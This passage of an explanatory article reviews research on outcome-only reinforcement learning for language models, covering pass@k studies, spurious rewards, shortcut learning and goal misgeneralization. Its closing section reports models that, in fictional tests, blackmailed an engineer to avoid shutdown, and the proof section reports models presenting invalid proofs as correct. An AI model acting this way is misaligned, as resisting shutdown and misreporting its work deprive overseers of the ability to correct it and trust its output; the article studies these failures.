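where N is the number of times the answer has appeared. An answer seen once earns +0.5, one seen four times earns 0, and one seen 100 times loses 0.4. The subtraction matters. Without it, the bonus made models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve their test results, perhaps because it kept sending them back to answers already known to be wrong.

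The researchers also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within the same group of attempts. With Llama and Qwen models of 8 and 7 billion parameters, both methods beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32. Scoring only the result therefore doesn't have to reduce variety. But when Yue and colleagues added another common safeguard, a small KL penalty for moving away from the base model, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply.

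### Adding a few examples at the limit

Keeping a model's answers varied helps it find solutions it can already produce. For problems it cannot yet solve, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added solutions from a teacher. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and recorded when it first succeeded. They then picked 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that seemed just beyond its reach, and fine-tuned it on worked solutions to these 20. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems chosen so that enough attempts would succeed. They repeated the procedure three times, testing the model again each time.

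The table gives average pass@256, in percent, over two AIME papers and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | RLVR with teaching and curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The full procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but one model gained 14 points and another lost 15. RLVR can therefore either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

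These results don't show that reinforcement learning alone created new abilities. Cai and colleagues did not test the teacher's examples without reinforcement learning, so their effects are hard to separate. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. In the curriculum study, Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single attempt, while the base version tested by Zhang, Lu and colleagues solved 20%. The two studies may have used different versions or settings. If the model in the curriculum study often reached its length limit or put its answer in the wrong format, part of its improvement would have come from fixing those problems.

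### Habits that a model needs at the start

Worked examples can also teach a model how to work through a problem. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

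Before training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check its results and to abandon an approach that wasn't working. It also more often set intermediate goals or worked backwards from the target. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of game solutions that showed these habits, it learned as well as Qwen. Solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well, provided they showed the same habits. Solutions of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders did not help, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement.

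When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. The two it strengthened were probably the most useful in a game where a player can try many combinations quickly. Other tasks may favour different habits. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, a few expert solutions likewise changed what later training could achieve.

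In another experiment, closer to mid-training, Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model pick out mathematical web pages that showed the useful habits and rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers. After training on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again matched Qwen at the game. A control model, trained on the same amount of rewritten mathematics with few of the habits, improved little. The habits therefore mattered more than additional mathematics, and they carried over from mathematical text to the game.

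Other work from 2025 supports this view of mid-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue describe a study in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning gained about as much from reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. Another study found that mid-training also reduces forgetting, because it narrows the gap between the text used in pretraining and the tasks used later.

### When random rewards work

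If a base model already has useful habits, almost any reward may bring them out. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from a starting point of 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
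| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of success | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with a random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a random reward gives no information about the answer and its average push on any step should be zero. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, improved little or got worse with it.

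The researchers traced part of the difference to the model's habit of writing Python code while solving maths problems, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of Qwen's solutions included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the other solutions. During training, the share with code rose to about 90%, even with spurious rewards. That shift alone would have raised accuracy by about 8 points, to about 57.6%, which is less than half of the improvement from random rewards. The researchers did not establish the exact mechanism.

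Contamination is another possible explanation. A test is contaminated if its problems, or their answers, were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination has made some reinforcement learning results unreliable, and notes that several methods with weak or random rewards worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Llama and OLMo. If a model has memorized the answers, a change in its style may be enough to make it produce them, without any improvement in its reasoning.

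Shao, Li and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this concern. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data cutoff, rewards for correct answers clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. The newer problems may also differ in difficulty, so the contrast doesn't prove contamination.

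These doubts affect some of the evidence more than others. Many of the studies that found only sharpening used Qwen2.5 and well-known maths tests. If the base model had memorised some of the answers, its pass@k at large k would overstate its reasoning ability. The synthetic arithmetic problems avoid this because the researchers generated all the training data themselves and removed duplicates. Countdown depends little on memorised knowledge. The newer Qwen3 comparison shows no obvious sign of memorisation, since its base model did no better on the 2022 and 2023 AIME exams than on later ones.

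### Measuring first, then teaching, then training

The experiments suggest that developers should first measure the pass rate on each kind of problem, then use examples to teach the missing operation, vocabulary or habit where the model almost never succeeds. They can then apply outcome-only rewards to problems that the model solves only sometimes, and measure again as it improves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within many attempts.

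Measuring a model's pass rate takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 problems, 256 attempts at each and three repetitions, as in the curriculum study, a developer would need up to 7.7 million rollouts, more than R1-Zero used in its entire training. Smaller trials leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that fails all eight of its attempts could still have a pass rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Even 256 straight failures are consistent with a rate of 1.2%, which is high enough for training to work if it runs long enough.

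Developers also can't tell from a low pass rate what is missing. The model may lack knowledge, or it may know the method but misread the prompt or put the answer in the wrong place. Shao, Li and colleagues found that Qwen's starting accuracy varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. Developers can easily check whether the prompt is the problem by changing it before they collect any worked solutions.

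Teaching by example requires a source of examples, which may not exist for the hardest problems. Examples aren't always necessary, since the small arithmetic models learned long calculations by combining short ones. Gandhi and colleagues showed that a model can also learn a useful habit from examples whose solutions are wrong. Neither result helps when the model needs a fact or technique that it has never encountered and can't build from what it knows.

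A high pass rate can mislead too. It may include false positives, which further training on the same problems will tend to preserve. It also measures only the parts of a skill that those problems require. A model pretrained on zoo stories could score almost perfectly on problems about zoos and still be unable to read a problem about schools.

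## How hidden gaps show when the tasks change

A model can earn nearly full marks in training with either a general method or a shortcut that works only on tasks like those it trained on. An outcome-only reward reinforces whichever succeeds more often, which may depend on how well the model had learned the general method beforehand.

### A shortcut that wins by two points

Suppose a model can solve its training problems in two ways (the numbers here are invented). The shortcut is to recognise the type of problem and apply the usual formula, which gives the right answer 97% of the time. The general method is to work out the answer from the conditions in the problem. This method is sound, but the model sometimes makes mistakes in applying it, so it succeeds only 95% of the time.

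If the model begins by using each approach half the time, the shortcut appears in 50.5% of its correct rollouts and 37.5% of its wrong ones, so training increases its use. The shortcut's advantage is small, but it exceeds the sampling error after about 190 rollouts with each approach, and R1-Zero's training included 5.3 million rollouts. By the end of a long run, the model uses the shortcut almost every time and scores 97%.

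When the tasks change, the usual formula often doesn't fit. The shortcut now succeeds only 40% of the time, so the model's score falls by 57 points. The method would still succeed 95% of the time. The model's training score didn't show this weakness, because a model that always used the method would have scored two points lower in training.

If mid-training had first taught the model to carry out the method with 99% reliability, the same reward would have favoured the method, and the model would have coped with the changed tasks. The reward depends only on how often an approach succeeds, so it can't favour a method for being general. The better method scored worse because the model lacked the skills to carry it out reliably.

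More varied training problems would also have helped. If more than about 3.5% of them had been of the changed kind, the shortcut's overall success rate would have fallen below 95%, and the method would have earned more reward than the shortcut. But the developer would have needed to know which change to include.

The example keeps the success rates fixed, but in real training they change. With practice, the model might reach a 99% success rate with the method before the shortcut takes over. But the more it relies on the shortcut, the less it practises the method, so a small early lead for the shortcut can become permanent.

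### The agent that ran past the coin

In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

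When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

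The agent's score on the moved coins can overstate how well it seeks them, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

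Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in training, whereas in the invented example the shortcut earned slightly more. When rewards are equal, Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn whichever behaviour is easier. A process reward for each move towards the coin would probably have made no difference, because in the training levels those moves also took the agent to the end.

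Varying the coin's position helped. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The agent then found coins wherever they were placed in the test levels.

A little variety in training wasn't always enough. In one maze game, the agent was a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

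In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing. It had learned to collect keys as a step towards opening chests, and it kept collecting them when it already had enough.

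These agents are a limited guide to language models because they started with no concept of a coin and could not take an instruction to fetch it. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge and can read an instruction that describes the change.

### From final answers to full proofs

Students qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad partly through the AIME, where only the final number counts, but the olympiad itself requires complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six problems from the 2025 olympiad to 11 reasoning models, many of which did very well on the AIME. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experts with olympiad experience marked the solutions to each problem out of 7, so a full set of proofs could earn 42 points.

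| Model | Average score out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 25% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19% |
| Each of the other seven | 0.9 to 2.0 | 2% to 5% |

The four leading models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. The other seven models wrote 168 solutions between them, and only one received full marks. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their solutions as correct. The most common faults were unjustified or invalid steps, and some solutions labelled an essential step trivial without proving it. The models also often used the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem.

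Two of the models' habits seem to come from training on final answers. The models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and claimed, without proof, that it held in general. This is often enough to earn the reward on a problem that asks only for a number. Many models also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't call for one. Asked which whole numbers k satisfy a certain condition, Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but then boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues blame methods such as GRPO for encouraging models to treat every problem as one with a boxed answer.

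The study doesn't establish that cause. It didn't test the models before reinforcement learning, when they might have written even worse proofs. The olympiad problems were also harder than those on the AIME, so the drop in scores reflects both harder problems and the switch from marking answers to marking proofs. A cleaner test would mark the same solutions twice, once for the answer and once for the proof.

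Later models have surpassed these scores. The original R1 earned only 2.0 points and the May version 12.6, although DeepSeek released the May version after the problems had become public. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of that contest's six problems, and in November 2026 the Lean community certified the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge had written with Claude. The best models are therefore no longer generally unable to write rigorous proofs.

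DeepSeek trained its model on proofs and rewarded their quality, so writing proofs was no longer different from what the model had been trained to do. This progress therefore doesn't show that training on final answers eventually carries over to proofs. The early models may have failed because of something their training left out, which developers could add once they knew about it.

Adding it also required a competent judge. When Petrov and colleagues asked three language models to mark the 2025 solutions, two gave far too many points, even with a marking scheme and a correct solution to consult. Human markers gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. A developer who had used that judge for training would have rewarded many of the same faults.

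### New rules for a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on the other side. It compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on an arithmetic puzzle whose rules changed between training and testing. The player must make 24 from four playing cards, using each card's value exactly once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, then as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time.

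With a jack, a king and two 2s, for example, the solution under the training rule is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24. Under the new rule, the same sum gives 11 + 13 + 2 + 2 = 28, so the player needs a different solution, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2. A model that has learned to count a jack as 10 regardless of the rule in the prompt will fail.

The second task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and one with images. The researchers also tested changes in appearance, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

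An 11-billion-parameter Llama model received some initial fine-tuning, then either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning. In the tests of changed rules, both methods used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates on the changed tasks, in percent, except for the two rows on new directions, which give the accuracy of individual moves.

| Change | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
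|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| New directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

In every row, reinforcement learning improved performance and further fine-tuning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising the cards in the images, although the reward didn't score recognition separately.

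The difference between the two training methods plausibly explains this. Fine-tuning makes every token of an example more likely, so each solution that counts a jack as 10 strengthens that habit. Under an outcome-only reward, a step that appears in every rollout doesn't become systematically more or less likely. Leaving the steps unconstrained was an advantage here because the model could keep its ability to read the rule in the prompt, even though training never required it.

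The result has limits, several of which Chu and colleagues report. Their model could try again after reading the checker's comments on its last answer. Reinforcement learning raised success on the new card values by 5.99 points with up to ten attempts, 2.99 points with five, and 0.48 points with one. Much of the improvement therefore depended on feedback, which RLVR on ordinary maths problems usually doesn't give. In the navigation task, the checker also scored each of the several outputs a route requires, rather than giving one reward at the end.

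The results also depended on how much fine-tuning the model had before reinforcement learning. Without any, every run on the card game failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker couldn't extract an answer. When the model had been fine-tuned too heavily, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one. Both failures support the claim that outcome-only training relies on abilities the model already has.

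Other work questions whether the weakness lies in imitation itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It also notes that, for fairly small models, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples all followed one rule. Examples with several rules might have taught the model to read the prompt, just as moving a few coins taught the game agent to look for them.

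### What changed in each test

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the tests changed the tasks in different ways. In the card game, the aim and the arithmetic stayed the same, and the prompt stated the new rule. In CoinRun, the change separated two things that had always occurred together, and nothing indicated to the agent which one mattered. In the olympiad, a correct answer was no longer enough, so the models needed a skill that final-answer rewards had never required.

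Outcome-only training should work best for changes like the one in the card game, provided the model can already read and apply a rule. The synthetic arithmetic experiments fit this pattern, since models transferred long calculations to a new kind of story only if they had already seen its vocabulary. Outcome-only training is more likely to fail when a shortcut and a sound method earned similar rewards before the change, but only the sound method works after it.

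Chu and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation, and in their tests it clearly did. The critics claim that gaps remain after outcome-only training, and both can be true. On the text-based card games under the new rule, the model trained with reinforcement learning did more than four times as well as the fine-tuned model but still failed 85% of the games.

None of these experiments compared an outcome-only reward with a process reward on changed tasks. Researchers could test the mechanism in the invented example by training two copies of a model with the same outcome-only reward, after teaching one to carry out the general method more reliably. If the mechanism is right, the two copies should score about the same in training but differ sharply once the shortcut stops working.

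### Conduct in unfamiliar situations

Developers face a similar problem when they train models to behave well. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for training that would prevent this in Claude, including in situations unlike the test.

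The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant in very similar dilemmas. A judge had kept only the examples in which the assistant didn't take the harmful option. This training reduced the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then produced examples in which the assistant made the same choice but was more likely to explain the ethical reasons for it. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text reduced it to about 1%.

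Selecting examples only by the assistant's action resembles an outcome-only reward, because it accepts a good choice whatever the reasons behind it. The better examples also explained the reasons to the user; none of the examples included a separate chain of thought. The comparison suggests that such explanations can teach a model something that correct actions alone do not.

Training on cases like the test improved the test score, but Kutasov and colleagues found no improvement in a broader set of automated audits. They warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

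In the most efficient examples, which looked quite different from the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the assistant for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that more closely resembled it, and gave better results in the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

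The original failure also fits a hidden gap. Most of Claude 4's training in good conduct used ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses to act. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats, without changing the users' requests, substantially reduced the problem.

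Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had described different specifications, because the examples were compatible with more than one set of values.

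Explaining the reasons hasn't solved the problem in general. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads Anthropic's research on what happens inside its models, and the team now prioritises finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and predicting how training will affect it.

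This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of outcome-only rewards. Most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though they report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. Li and colleagues varied the documents, not the reward. The results show that narrow training can leave gaps whatever the method, so the critics' second claim may describe a problem that outcome-only training shares with other methods.

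### Uneven ability is not the same as failed transfer

People who use AI agents every day also notice that the agents do some jobs much better than others. OpenAI measured this among its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

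The agents may have done worse at writing such code because they had trained on the first kind of task and not the second, but the code may also be harder to write, or its success easier to judge strictly. Both success rates could also rise without any change in transfer. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so these increases don't measure ability alone.

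To find out whether distribution shift contributes to the unevenness, OpenAI would have to compare the agents' performance on equally difficult tasks that do and don't resemble their training tasks. Outsiders can't make that comparison because they don't know what the agents trained on.
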